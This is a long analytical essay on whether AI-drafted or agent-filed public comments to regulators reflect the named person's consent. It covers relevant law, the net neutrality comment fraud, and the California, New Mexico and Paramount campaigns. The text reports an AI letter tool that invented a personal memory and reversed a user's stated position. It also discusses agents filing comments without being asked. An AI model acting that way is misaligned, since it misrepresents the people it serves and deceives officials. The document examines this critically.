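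The bill meets some of these wishes. It does not ban AI drafting or campaigns, and it describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process". But Public Citizen distinguishes legitimate help from fraud by whether a real person holds the view, and neither of the bill's tests would establish that. The memo concedes that it may be hard to tell a person's AI-assisted comment from one that a bot wrote to skew the result, and it calls for technology to identify fake comments.

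Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, discusses a second bill, H.R. 9915, which two Republicans and a Democrat introduced on 23 July 2026. It mainly targets software that copies websites to train AI, but it would also forbid anyone to intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI service. Brown notes that AI agents increasingly visit websites on behalf of individuals. Brandt's agent could violate this prohibition by ticking a box to say it was human, even with her full approval. The bill was still in committee in late September.

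### Laws against false names

Federal criminal law addresses lies more directly than missing consent. The notice on Regulations.gov warns about the offence in section 1001 of the criminal code, which carries up to five years in prison. A person who files a comment under Brandt's name without asking has made a false statement. But to convict, a prosecutor must also show that the statement was material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision.

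A forger can more easily argue that a stolen name made no difference when the agency insists that it weighs only arguments. An invented eyewitness account of smoke is therefore easier to prosecute than a stolen name under a form letter. The law is strongest against false comments that officials use as testimony, and weaker against the large-scale misuse of names that most worries the public.

State laws against impersonation come closer to addressing the injury. Section 528.5 of California's penal code covers anyone who knowingly "and without consent" credibly impersonates another actual person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The offence carries up to a year in jail. Brandt's agreement rules out this offence regardless of who wrote the comment or what sent it, as the consent position says it should.

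The other elements leave gaps. An invented commenter is not an "actual person". A campaign that used Brandt's name without permission to raise its comment count might say it never meant to harm or defraud anyone, though a court could decide that deceiving the agency was fraud. And when an AI agent files an unauthorized comment because it misjudged what Brandt wanted, probably nobody has knowingly impersonated her. State prosecutors have still had some success in pursuing companies behind false comments.

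California also has a bot law, which as enacted in 2018 forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. A comment to a regulator is neither a sale nor an election message, so Brandt's agent could file one without identifying itself. If such a law covered public comments, officials would know when software was involved but not whether anyone had authorized it.

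### Disclosure in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals over building projects in England, tells people to disclose when they have used AI to create or alter evidence in a case. Under its September 2024 guidance, they should label the material, name the tool and declare that they take responsibility for the content's factual accuracy. People remain free to use AI, and inspectors don't have to guess from the style whether they did.

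The declaration of responsibility is the most useful part for questions of consent. It gives the inspector a person who has adopted the evidence and can answer for it, which neither test in H.R. 9643 would provide. It also suits a planning appeal, where the inspector relies on documents and photographs that software can invent, but it would be excessive for someone who only wants to add their name to an objection. It depends on people's honesty, and a forger would presumably sign it too.

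Select committees of the House of Commons, which investigate policy and the work of government, likewise put responsibility on the witness. Anyone who sends written evidence must say whether it comes from them personally or from an organisation, and knowingly misleading a committee can be a contempt of Parliament. A group can therefore speak for its members, but the committee should know that it is hearing from the group. It would not know this if a thousand agents each sent the group's evidence as a personal submission.

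Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to generate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose it if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Brandt would rarely come under this duty if she lived in Europe. The act requires disclosure only from "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It is also doubtful that a comment to a regulator counts as text published to inform the public, even if the regulator later puts it online, because it is meant to persuade officials. The duty would apply much more clearly to a clean-air group that used AI to write a public briefing on the factory, though the group wouldn't have to disclose this if an editor checked the briefing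 and took responsibility for it.

Like the British declaration, the exception depends more on the person who reviews a text and takes responsibility for it than on the software that wrote it. If regulators applied the same test to comments, Brandt's approval of a draft would meet it, but her January instruction would not, because she had reviewed nothing when she gave it.

Another part of Article 50 covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Companies must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that exchanged emails with an official about Brandt's comment might well fall under this rule. The official would then learn that software was replying, but not necessarily whether Brandt had approved the replies.

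### What AI companies allow

The companies that supply these agents have their own rules, which cover some conduct that the law doesn't. OpenAI bans campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is more specific about scale and concealment. It prohibits mass automated messages to public officials that hide their artificial origin, and political movements that misrepresent their source or size. Google's policy of December 2024 on generative AI forbids trying to deceive others by impersonating someone without disclosure or by passing off generated content as solely human work.

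One comment that Brandt approved would be unlikely to break Anthropic's or Google's rules. But if a hundred thousand people each gave their agent a similar instruction, no single user would have acted at scale. The company whose systems run all the agents might be the only one able to see the pattern.

A company can also see what an air agency can't, such as whether the user opened the draft and what permission the agent relied on. It could refuse to file a comment until the user approves the text. But these policies are terms between a company and its customers. The air agency has no say in them and normally can't tell which company's software sent a comment. Someone who dislikes the terms can also run an openly available model on their own computer.

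## Form letters and organised campaigns before and after AI

Advocacy groups were sending letters in other people's names long before AI agents could. If Carol Brandt may sign a clean-air group's letter about the glass factory without having written any of it, a defender of AI drafting can fairly ask why she may not sign a chatbot's letter that she agrees to just as much. But an official who receives a thousand identical letters can tell that the signers didn't write them, and may not be able to tell this from a chatbot's letter.

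### From mailing list to inbox

A form-letter campaign starts with a list of names and email addresses, and often postal addresses. An advocacy group builds the list from its members, donors and people who signed its earlier petitions, or hires a company that already has one.

The group then writes an appeal to Brandt and a letter for her to send to the air agency. The appeal tells her that the agency is about to let the factory check its smoke only in daylight. The appeal has to get her to open the letter, so it is usually the more alarming of the two.

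Brandt then follows a link to a page where the letter is already written, perhaps with her name and address filled in. She can often edit the text, and when she presses the button she authorizes this one letter. Nobody asks her again, so the campaign's claim to speak for its supporters depends on that moment.

Finally, the group's software delivers the letter. It either uses Brandt's address to find the officials who represent her or sends all the letters to one agency. It may send every supporter's letter from the same server or email address. An agency that receives a thousand letters this way has to trust the group that each one came from a separate click.

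A form letter differs from degree 3 on the scale of delegation only in that a human wrote it. Anyone who accepts a form letter as Brandt's therefore has no reason based on consent to reject a letter that her AI agent wrote and she approved.

### What identical letters give away

Officials don't much like form letters, but they know how to interpret them. A manager who opens the same four paragraphs for the thirtieth time can tell that somebody organised the campaign, that the senders didn't write the text, and that each probably spent about a minute on it. The manager can then count the names and decide how much weight to give that effort.

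Form letters are a poor tool for astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsor's campaign as spontaneous public support. A sponsor can keep its name out of the letter, but the repeated wording still shows that someone organised the campaign.

In May 2021 more than 80 organisations and individuals, including the ACLU, Greenpeace and Planned Parenthood, wrote to defend mass comments to the Administrative Conference of the United States, which was preparing recommendations on them. According to Free Press, a media-policy group whose sister organisation signed the letter, they feared that agencies would treat genuine mass comments as "an undue burden" and display them in ways that hid how many people had commented. Many of the signers work to alert people when a rule is open for comment. They argued that discouraging mass comments would silence people shut out of other formal policymaking, particularly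 people of colour. They wanted agencies to use better software to process the comments, however many there were.

The groups are right that campaigns improve access, since people can't comment on a docket they have never heard of. But their argument doesn't show that a campaign's total measures public opinion, because the total also depends on the length of the mailing list and the quality of the appeal. The argument also covers only comments from people who agreed to send them. The groups set that limit themselves, a week after New York's attorney general published evidence of campaigns that had submitted comments without people's consent.

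### Clicks that never happened

The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that a campaign funded by the broadband industry generated more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, and that a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it. The office could not trace another 1.6 million against repeal, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the United States.

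The Californian, a computer science student, used software to invent the names and addresses, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy*. The industry's campaign mostly used the names of real people. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on it, or about 50 cents per comment. According to internal documents, the aim was to show "widespread grassroots support" for repeal, which would give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

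The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to find supporters through advertisements offering gift cards and sweepstakes entries. Nearly all of these companies fabricated the consumers' responses instead, according to Insurance Journal (2023). They copied names and addresses they had already collected and told the campaign that these people had agreed to join. One company copied details stolen in a data breach and posted online.

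Subcontracting made the fraud harder to see. A company called Ifficient had no supporters of its own, so it hired other lead generators and passed more than 840,000 of their fake responses to its client. Several contracts separated the industry group that paid for such a comment to the commission from the person whose name it carried. The attorney general's office criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's involvement. But it found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that the companies had not broken New York law.

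The lead generators paid instead. In 2021 Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media settled for more than $4.4 million in total and agreed to change how they ran such campaigns. Fluent was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments. In 2023 Ifficient, LCX and Lead ID settled for $615,000 in total. LCX and Lead ID had each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people. Lead ID paid $30,000, or two cents for each person whose response it fabricated.

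Investigators found that lead generators in the same industry had also produced more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings and over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and other officials.

A database of names and a simple program were enough to do this without a chatbot. Form letters gave no protection, because repeated wording could show the commission that somebody had organised the comments, but not that the people named on them had never been asked. The case therefore doesn't support a rule of trusting form letters and distrusting AI. It also shows that a campaign's client may have little reason to check for consent when it is paying for volume.

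### A thousand letters, a thousand wordings

Form letters were also tolerable because they were repetitive, and AI affects that repetition. Software often finds duplicates by breaking each comment into overlapping runs of a few words and counting how many runs two comments share.

The sentence "Please require the glass factory to check its smoke at night" contains nine runs of three words. If a supporter adds "As a mother" at the start, it has twelve runs, including the original nine. The two versions share nine of twelve runs, or 75%, and the software can safely group them. A chatbot asked to make the same request in other words might write "The state should make the glassworks monitor its emissions after dark", which shares no three-word run with the original.

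Newer software can compare meanings, so it would group both sentences together because they ask for the same thing. But the group would also include a letter from a retired chemist who had never heard of the campaign and happened to agree with it. Bridget Dooling, who studies rulemaking, told Nextgov/FCW in 2023 that millions of "unique and substantive" comments could strain an agency's staff. Grouping by meaning may ease that problem, since staff can again read each argument once, but they can't use it to identify which letters came from the same campaign.

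A letter from a campaign and a spontaneous letter imply different things about everyone who stayed silent. If a thousand people write separately, a legislator may reasonably assume that many others feel the same and didn't get round to writing. If the thousand letters came from an organiser who emailed 25,000 people, then 24,000 people either ignored the appeal or never opened it. Officials who recognise a campaign know to ask how many people it approached, but they have no reason to ask when the thousand letters all look different.

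Varied wording is not always misleading, however. Suppose the clean-air group's page asks each supporter what they have noticed, and its software writes a letter from the answer. Brandt's letter would describe the plume at half past four, and a neighbour's might describe soot on the washing. These letters differ because the senders have different things to report, which makes them more useful to the air agency than form letters. If the software simply gives everyone the same argument in different words, the agency learns nothing about the senders from the variety, which also hides the organiser. An organiser could vary the wording honestly by naming itself in every letter.

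A letter that Brandt approved is hers in either case, as much as a form letter would be. The objection to cosmetic rewording is that it misleads the reader about how the letters came to be written, and her consent doesn't answer that objection. She may not even know about the rewording, since she sees only her own copy.

AI can also produce letters that look coordinated when nobody has coordinated them. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that lets someone register an objection to, for example, housing projects, and then sends their comment to every project under review. If thousands of people signed up separately, officials might receive thousands of letters making the same points because one model had written them all. Similar letters would then no longer be good evidence of an organiser.

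### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-known suspected case of AI in a comment campaign comes from Southern California. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

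Reporters at the Los Angeles Times later used public-records requests to trace the emails to a company called CiviClick. Their investigation, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, quotes the company calling itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for using CiviClick to run the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the reporters' questions about who had paid.

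By the company's account, this was an ordinary campaign on a large scale. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". If so, about 4% responded. That is a believable rate for an emailed appeal, but the organisers of a fabricated campaign could claim a similar one.

Nobody has established that AI wrote any of the emails. The headline attributes them to AI, but the reporters wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used the technology. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing custom letters as an alternative to repetitive ones. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger has since denied that the company used such tools in this campaign. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial.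 The district examined the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but did not conclude that AI had generated the emails.

Two oddities in the emails do not establish that a chatbot wrote them or that they were sent without permission. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. A chatbot could have made that mistake, but so could a person who sent the wrong official a letter meant for a sympathetic mayor. Staff also received several messages that appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. Campaign software often sends letters this way for people who have agreed to it, so the shared address shows that the company sent the messages, but not whether it had permission.

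The emails' effect on the vote is uncertain too. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored trade article that they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", though he has an interest in saying so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, as he pointed out, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the district imposed bans or penalties on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about what new heaters would cost.

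### Five replies from 172 people

To find out whether the senders had agreed, the district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people named on the emails and asked whether they had submitted a comment or authorized somebody else to send one. This was a good question because a resident who had let CiviClick send the email could truthfully say yes. Only five people replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

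Three out of five is 60%, but the other 167 people's answers are unknown. The share of all 172 who would deny sending a comment could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to about 99%. It would be about 2% if all 167 confirmed sending one, leaving only 3 denials, and about 99% if none did, making 170.

Narrowing this range requires an assumption about who answers such a message. If people who had agreed and people who hadn't were equally likely to reply, the split of three denials to two confirmations would hold for the whole sample. But someone who discovers a stranger's opinion under their own name may be much more likely to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button. If they were ten times as likely, each confirmation would represent ten times as many people as each denial, and the split would become 3 to 20. The bias could also run the other way, because a campaign that invents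 supporters may give them dead email addresses, which produce no replies.

| Who was more likely to reply | People in the sample who would deny it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not agreed, by ten times | 22 of 172 | 13% |
| Neither | 103 of 172 | 60% |
| People who had agreed, by ten times | 161 of 172 | 94% |

Even the middle row is uncertain. If the five people who replied were a random sample of the 172, its standard 95% confidence interval would still run from about 15% to 95%.

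Getting more replies from the 172 people the district contacted would have helped more than contacting additional people. If the district had chosen the 172 at random and all of them had replied, their answers would have given the rate among all 20,000 to within seven or eight percentage points. Only about 3% replied. At that response rate, writing to ten times as many people would have produced some 50 replies and left the same doubt about everyone else.

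A denial can also be mistaken, because someone who pressed a button on a phone between two other tasks may not remember it. The three denials therefore don't prove fraud, but they are serious enough to investigate. If the sample was typical, even the lowest possible rate would mean that about 350 people had their names on emails they didn't recognise.

Complaints about similar campaigns elsewhere add to the suspicion. Takemura cites an E&E News report that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the emails against air-quality rules that carried their names. Speak4, another company that advertises its use of AI, ran that campaign. These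 denials are evidence that both campaigns used some people's names without their consent, but they don't show whether AI wrote the emails or what happened at South Coast.

In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate two campaigns against air rules. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes the comments as AI-generated in its headline, which is more than the evidence supports. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, according to Takemura. The board had sent the rules back to a committee without saying when it would reconsider them.

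In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, which would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. It would also specify that "person" and "member of the public" in open-meeting and public-records laws do not include AI systems. In a case like South Coast, the deciding fact should be whether the people named on the emails agreed to them, not whether AI wrote them. If they never agreed, the district should not count the emails, even if a human wrote every one. If they did agree, but CiviClick's software had helped with the wording, the bill might let the district ignore thousands of residents because of the vendor's choice of tools.

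### Project Jupiter

Investigators in New Mexico have learned more about a campaign that used an old-fashioned form letter. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, is under construction in the south of the state. One of its developers needs an air permit for the fuel cells that would power it, and the New Mexico Environment Department accepted comments on the application until 6 July 2026.

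A week before that deadline, *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (Bowling, 2026) described what had happened to three people in three cities. Canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts approached them at a petrol station or outside a grocery shop and asked what they thought of the data centre. All three said they were sceptical or opposed. They gave the canvassers their email addresses, in one case expecting a survey. Soon afterwards, each received an email thanking them for commenting and found an identical letter of support under their name. Somebody had apparently treated their agreement to hear from the project as agreement to speak in its favour.

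Comments were also filed in the names of people who had given the canvassers nothing. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*, reports that Cristina Parajón, a state representative, had never spoken to a canvasser, but somebody had filed a comment in her name using her official email address. Darien Fernandez, a town councillor in Taos, found that the comment in his name gave his real email address and a Washington, D.C., phone number that wasn't his. Tammy Fiebelkorn, an Albuquerque councillor, gave the time of the false comment in her name as 10:13 on the morning of 3 July. In the City of Albuquerque's *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments* (2026), she said she had neither submitted it nor authorized anyone to use her name.

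Oracle denied authorizing any comment without the resident's consent. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026) says that anyone could comment through a form on the project's website, and that the site passed on everything it received, including hundreds of comments against the project. On this account, anyone who entered a false name had abused the form. Oracle also said that the disputed comments it had finished reviewing came from residents who shared a name with somebody else, and that others needed further investigation. A shared name could explain some of the complaints, but not a comment that used Parajón's official email address.

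By August, people had told the New Mexico Environment Department that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments, or roughly one in 400, might be fraudulent (*NMED bolsters public comment protections*, 2026). Unlike the South Coast audit, this figure depends on people coming forward unprompted, so it leaves out people who never noticed a comment in their name or didn't report it. The department has since begun emailing commenters to ask them to confirm or disown their comments.

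### What an internet address can show

On 14 October 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sent the department an analysis of all 17,419 comments, whose findings Bowling (2026) describes in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*. Because the letters' text could not show who had agreed to them, Torrez's office examined how the comments had arrived, including the internet addresses of the devices or servers that sent them. Each pattern it found could have resulted from either innocent activity or wrongdoing.

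| Pattern | How it could arise with consent | How it could arise without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 10,600 copies of one supportive letter, from about 9,000 internet addresses | Supporters send the letter from their own phones and computers | Somebody works through a list of names and disguises the source by using many addresses |
| About 4,700 comments, mostly opposed, from 17 addresses | Advocacy groups' servers forward comments that supporters approved | A few people file thousands of comments under other people's names |
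| 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations, from one computer | An assistant files comments that each of them approved | One person impersonates them all |

The supportive letters made up about 60% of the file. Most of the addresses behind them sent a single comment, as they would in an honest campaign. Many of the letters also matched a list of supporters associated with the project's website, but most of them gave phone numbers from outside New Mexico. Some residents will have kept an old number after moving, though probably not most. Fernandez's experience suggests another explanation, that somebody else filled in the form. Somebody else filling in the form would be grounds for suspicion about a letter, but not proof that the person named on it had refused.

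The opposing comments averaged more than 270 per address. That looks much worse, but the agency would see the same pattern if a few organisations had forwarded their members' comments. Opponents had commented through organisations on an earlier application for the same project. Sierra Club's *1,500 New Mexicans Agree* (2026) reports that the club's supporters sent more than 1,500 comments through it and that thousands more came through other groups. The attorney general's findings don't establish whether the 17 addresses belonged to such groups.

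Several of the officials named on the 22 comments told Torrez's office that they had neither written nor authorized them, which casts doubt on an innocent explanation. The use of a single computer would not have raised the same doubt, because a clerk could have submitted the comments for the officials.

Investigators can use the patterns to decide where to look, but not to separate an authorized relay from a fraud. Torrez wrote that his letter "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment" and did not describe anyone's intent. He was less careful when he concluded that many of the comments did not come from people "acting on their own", because that is true of every form letter. People who click on a campaign's page are acting with an organiser's help, and the department needs to know whether the people named on these comments did that.

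Torrez asked the department to set the flagged comments aside, mark them as unverified, and seek a ruling on whether they should count as evidence of "significant public interest". He advised it to consider reopening the comment period if the records could not be verified. The two largest groups make up more than four-fifths of the file, so excluding them would remove most of the recorded public response, including comments from everyone in those groups who had taken part honestly. Marking them as unverified is a better interim step, because the department can still consider the form letter's argument without counting each of the 10,000 copies as a separate supporter. Torrez also asked the developers and their vendors to preserve their records, which might show what each person saw on the screen and whether they pressed the button. The internet addresses can't show either.

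Bowling's reports don't mention AI in connection with the comments, and nobody would have needed it to file thousands of copies of one letter. But AI agents would make shared internet addresses harder to interpret as evidence of fraud. If Brandt's agent runs in the same company's data centre as thousands of others, their comments may all reach the air agency from a handful of addresses, as the opposing comments did in New Mexico. An agency that took this as a sign of fraud would reject comments from people who had approved every word. It might also accept a letter like the one in Johnny Acosta's name if it treated separate addresses as a sign that comments were genuine.

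## What counts as authorization

Three New Mexico residents gave Project Jupiter's canvassers an email address and later found letters of support under their names. California law does little to stop a campaign from treating a small agreement like this as permission to write in someone's name. It forbids lobbyists to send officials a message in a real person's name "except with the consent of the real person", but the summary of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1736* (2026) does not define consent. The bill, which the governor signed in July, extends the ban to companies that employ lobbyists (LegiScan, *CA AB1736*, 2026).

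Seven questions would tell an official whether Carol Brandt had authorized a comment on the glass factory:

1. Are you the person named, and did you agree?
2. Did you know who would receive the comment, and that your name might be published?
3. Is the position yours?
4. Are the statements about your life true?
5. Did you see the text, or set limits that it stays within?
6. Did you know whose interests the tool serves?
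7. Could you have withdrawn?

### What each condition is worth

Nobody disputes that Brandt herself must have agreed. Without her agreement, the comment puts a view on the public record that she may not hold. Agreeing takes her almost no effort, though proving to a stranger that she agreed can take a lot of work.

The California bill SB 1159 would exclude AI systems from the meaning of "person". The word would still cover human beings and legally recognised organisations, according to the California Senate Privacy Committee's April analysis, *SB 1159* (2026). An agent therefore could not comment on its own behalf, but the bill leaves open whether a comment that Brandt told her agent to file is hers. Oakland Privacy, the only organisation listed as opposing the bill, feared that officials would answer unwelcome speech with "you're not human, you're an AI". It would be harder for officials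 to dismiss Brandt this way if they had to ask whether she had agreed to the comment.

Brandt also needs to know who will read the comment and whether her name will appear on it. She told her sister about the soot, but her brother-in-law could also read about it if he searched a public docket. For a single comment, one extra line on the approval prompt can tell her this. A standing instruction is harder because in January nobody knows which agencies will issue draft permits. She could still agree to comments going to "state and local air agencies, which may publish my name".

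The position has to be Brandt's because officials may count it. How demanding this condition is depends on what a position includes. Brandt wants monitoring at night but has no opinion on which paragraph of the federal rules requires it, and no lawyer would expect a client to have one. The condition should therefore cover what the comment asks the official to do, and the software can supply the legal reasoning.

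Only Brandt knows whether statements about her life are true. She could check each one, as she did when she deleted the mention of children from the chatbot's draft. Or she could forbid her agent to state any fact about her that she hasn't supplied. That rule works even when she doesn't see the text, but it makes the letter duller. Congressional staff say they want personal stories and seldom get them, so a company that sells letter-writing software has a commercial reason to let the software make them up.

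Seeing the text protects Brandt against mistakes she could not have anticipated. It takes time, though, and does little for her neighbour who speaks only Vietnamese, unless the tool translates the English letter back. Limits on the agent can give some of the same protection if somebody else could check a comment against them. Somebody else could check a comment against "Ask for stricter monitoring on air permits within five miles of my house", but only Brandt could tell whether the agent had complied with "Say what I would want".

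If Brandt knows that a clean-air group or a gas company supplied the tool, she will probably read its drafts more carefully. But disclosure can expose supporters of unpopular causes to retaliation. The US Supreme Court ruled for this reason in 1958 that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list. A campaign could meet the condition by naming whoever commissioned the tool and any company that stands to gain from the letters, without listing every donor.

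Finally, people change their minds. Letting Brandt withdraw her comment before the deadline causes the air agency little trouble. Withdrawing it afterwards would remove evidence that the agency may already have relied on, so at that stage she should only be able to add a correction. She also can't use the right to withdraw if she doesn't know that a comment exists, so an agent acting on a standing instruction has to tell her what it is about to file.

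### The conditions at each degree

The table applies these conditions to Brandt's five comments. The last column marks where the three positions disagree.

| Condition | 1. AI edits | 2. AI drafts | 3. One approval | 4. Standing instruction | 5. Unasked | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes | To a kind of comment | No | Whether agreeing in advance is enough |
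| She knew the recipient and that her name might appear | Yes | Yes | If the prompt tells her | In general terms | No | None |
| The position is hers | Yes | If she reads the draft | If she reads the draft | If she still holds it in June | If the guess is right | Whether a view formed in January counts in June |
| Facts about her are true | If she is honest | If she checks them | If she checks them | If the agent uses only what she supplied | If the guess is right | How much it matters when nobody uses the comment as testimony |
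| She saw the text or set limits | Saw it | Saw it | Could have seen it | Set limits | Neither | Whether limits can replace reading |
| She knew whose interests the tool serves | If the supplier tells her | If the supplier tells her | If the supplier tells her | If the supplier tells her | If the supplier tells her | Whether it matters for a sound argument |
| She could withdraw | Until she sends it | Until she sends it | Until she taps "Allow" | If the agent warns her first | Only after filing | Whether later approval can repair a comment |

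The sharpest disagreement is over standing instructions. Someone who thinks consent is enough can accept Brandt's instruction because it has limits that others can check, but someone who agrees with Mill will reject it because Brandt has never thought about this permit. Those who look at how officials use a comment would admit one made under the instruction as an argument, hesitate to include it in a tally, and refuse to treat it as testimony.

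In Brandt's case, the agent has no good reason to go ahead without her. The air agency has to allow at least 30 days for comments, which is plenty of time to show her a draft and ask what she has seen. The case for acting alone is stronger when a city council publishes its agenda on Friday and votes on Monday, or when she is in hospital. An agent could also send her the draft and file it after a week unless she objects. This lets her stop the comment, but it treats her silence as agreement even though the message may have gone to her spam folder.

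People divide differently over approval given after the agent has acted. Suppose Brandt finds the comment her agent filed without being asked, reads it twice and decides she agrees. A strict defender of consent will be uneasy, because the agent had no permission when it acted. Yet Mill might prefer this comment to the one filed under Brandt's standing instruction, because Brandt has at least considered the request in this one.

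Later approval may not authorize a filing if the deadline has already passed. In 1994 the US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal that the Federal Election Commission had filed without the necessary permission from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Court. The Solicitor General approved the filing months later, but the Court held that this was too late because the time for appealing had run out.

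The same rule would suit public comments. Brandt gains no improper advantage by adopting the comment before the comment period closes, because she could still file her own. If she adopted it later, she would be commenting late, with the advantage of hindsight that DeMott describes. An agency that asks people to confirm comments filed in their names, as New Mexico's environment department now does, should therefore ask both whether they agree now and whether they agreed before the deadline.

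### Fourteen words about a merger

In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities sent text messages to Californians about a lawsuit involving Paramount. It warned that the company could move elsewhere, at a cost of thousands of jobs, if the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused to settle. Bonta was leading a coalition of states that had sued to block Paramount's $110 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery.

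Rachel Antell, who finds and checks archive footage for documentaries, had signed an open letter against the merger. In *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'*, Antell (2026) describes visiting the group's website on 20 August. The site offered to help her write to Bonta and suggested that she describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job. Instead, she typed 14 words thanking Bonta for "working to BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs".

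Moments later a draft arrived in her inbox for her to send, signed with her name, email address and ZIP code. It began with a memory she had never described, of "a time when finding consistent work felt impossible", and ended by urging Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the merger.

Tanner Kelly, the group's spokesman, also founded Influent, the company whose software wrote the letters. He called them "AI-assisted" and said the software helped people tell their "real" stories. The best point in his favour is that senders could review a letter before sending it. The tool stopped at degree 2 on the scale of delegation, so its draft would misrepresent Antell to Bonta only if she sent it. Kelly also pointed out that she had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and typed a contrary answer to see what would happen. She doesn't deny knowing what kind of campaign it was.

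Her motive doesn't excuse the result. Software that reverses an instruction written in capital letters is unlikely to follow a vague one more accurately. The draft failed the conditions on position and on facts about her life, so her own reading of it was the only protection left.

The group did not disclose whose interests the tool served either, so a user who asked who was behind the letters could not have found out. *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Kelly refused to name the group's funders but said the campaign was "operated independently of Paramount". Warner Bros. Discovery denied paying for the messages, and Paramount did not respond. The group had been incorporated only in June.

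After Antell published her account, Kelly emailed her to say that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened". *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (Antell, 2026) reports that he said the group had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system from "inventing or inferring personal details". The words she quotes cover the false memory but not the reversed position, which was the more serious error. The page then listed the survey as closed, so the group appears to have withdrawn the tool.

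Kelly also wrote that thousands of real Californians had taken part. If so, some of them may have sent letters with errors they missed. When Antell wrote on 10 September, she had seen nothing on the group's website telling participants to check their letters. Anyone who did not know their letter was wrong had no practical chance to correct or withdraw it.

Bonta settled the case in September. In *Rob Bonta Defends Paramount-Warner Bros. Settlement*, Manfredi (2026) reports that Bonta insisted the threat to move Paramount out of California and other politicians' calls to settle had "no influence" on him. Whether the letters influenced him is unknown.

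### Letters for supporters only

The same group had campaigned that July in Knox County, Tennessee, during a dispute over Flock cameras that read car number plates. Sledge (2026), in *Flock Partnered With Nonprofit That Uses AI to Rally Public Support*, reports that Ashley Smith received a text message asking her to support the cameras. The group offered AI help with an email to officials, but Smith noticed that it would supply text only if she said she was in favour. She wrote her own email instead, objecting to the campaign.

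If Smith is right, the tool handled opponents better in Tennessee, where it declined to write for them, than in California, where it reversed their views. Each supporter's letter could then meet the condition on position, but the letters together would still be weak evidence of how many residents opposed the cameras.

That is also true of ordinary advocacy. Americans for Prosperity's *Tell Knox County Commissioners* invited residents to sign a letter against the same cameras, and offered nothing to people who liked them. The invitation appeared on the organisation's website, so anyone who signed could see who was asking. The text message to Smith, however, revealed little about its origins. Sledge found that the campaign came from what the group called a "partnership" with Flock, though the group's website also said it had "independently designed and managed" the work with residents.

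How the letters reached officials is less clear. Antell cites only one resident's claim, made on Facebook, that the website sent the letters straight to the county commission with the participant's name attached, and neither Flock nor the group answered Sledge's questions. If the claim is true, Kelly's defence that senders can review the letters would not apply in Tennessee. Sieber (2026) reports in *Knox County joins cities nationwide in removing Flock cameras* that the commission voted to remove the cameras anyway.

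### What a click proves

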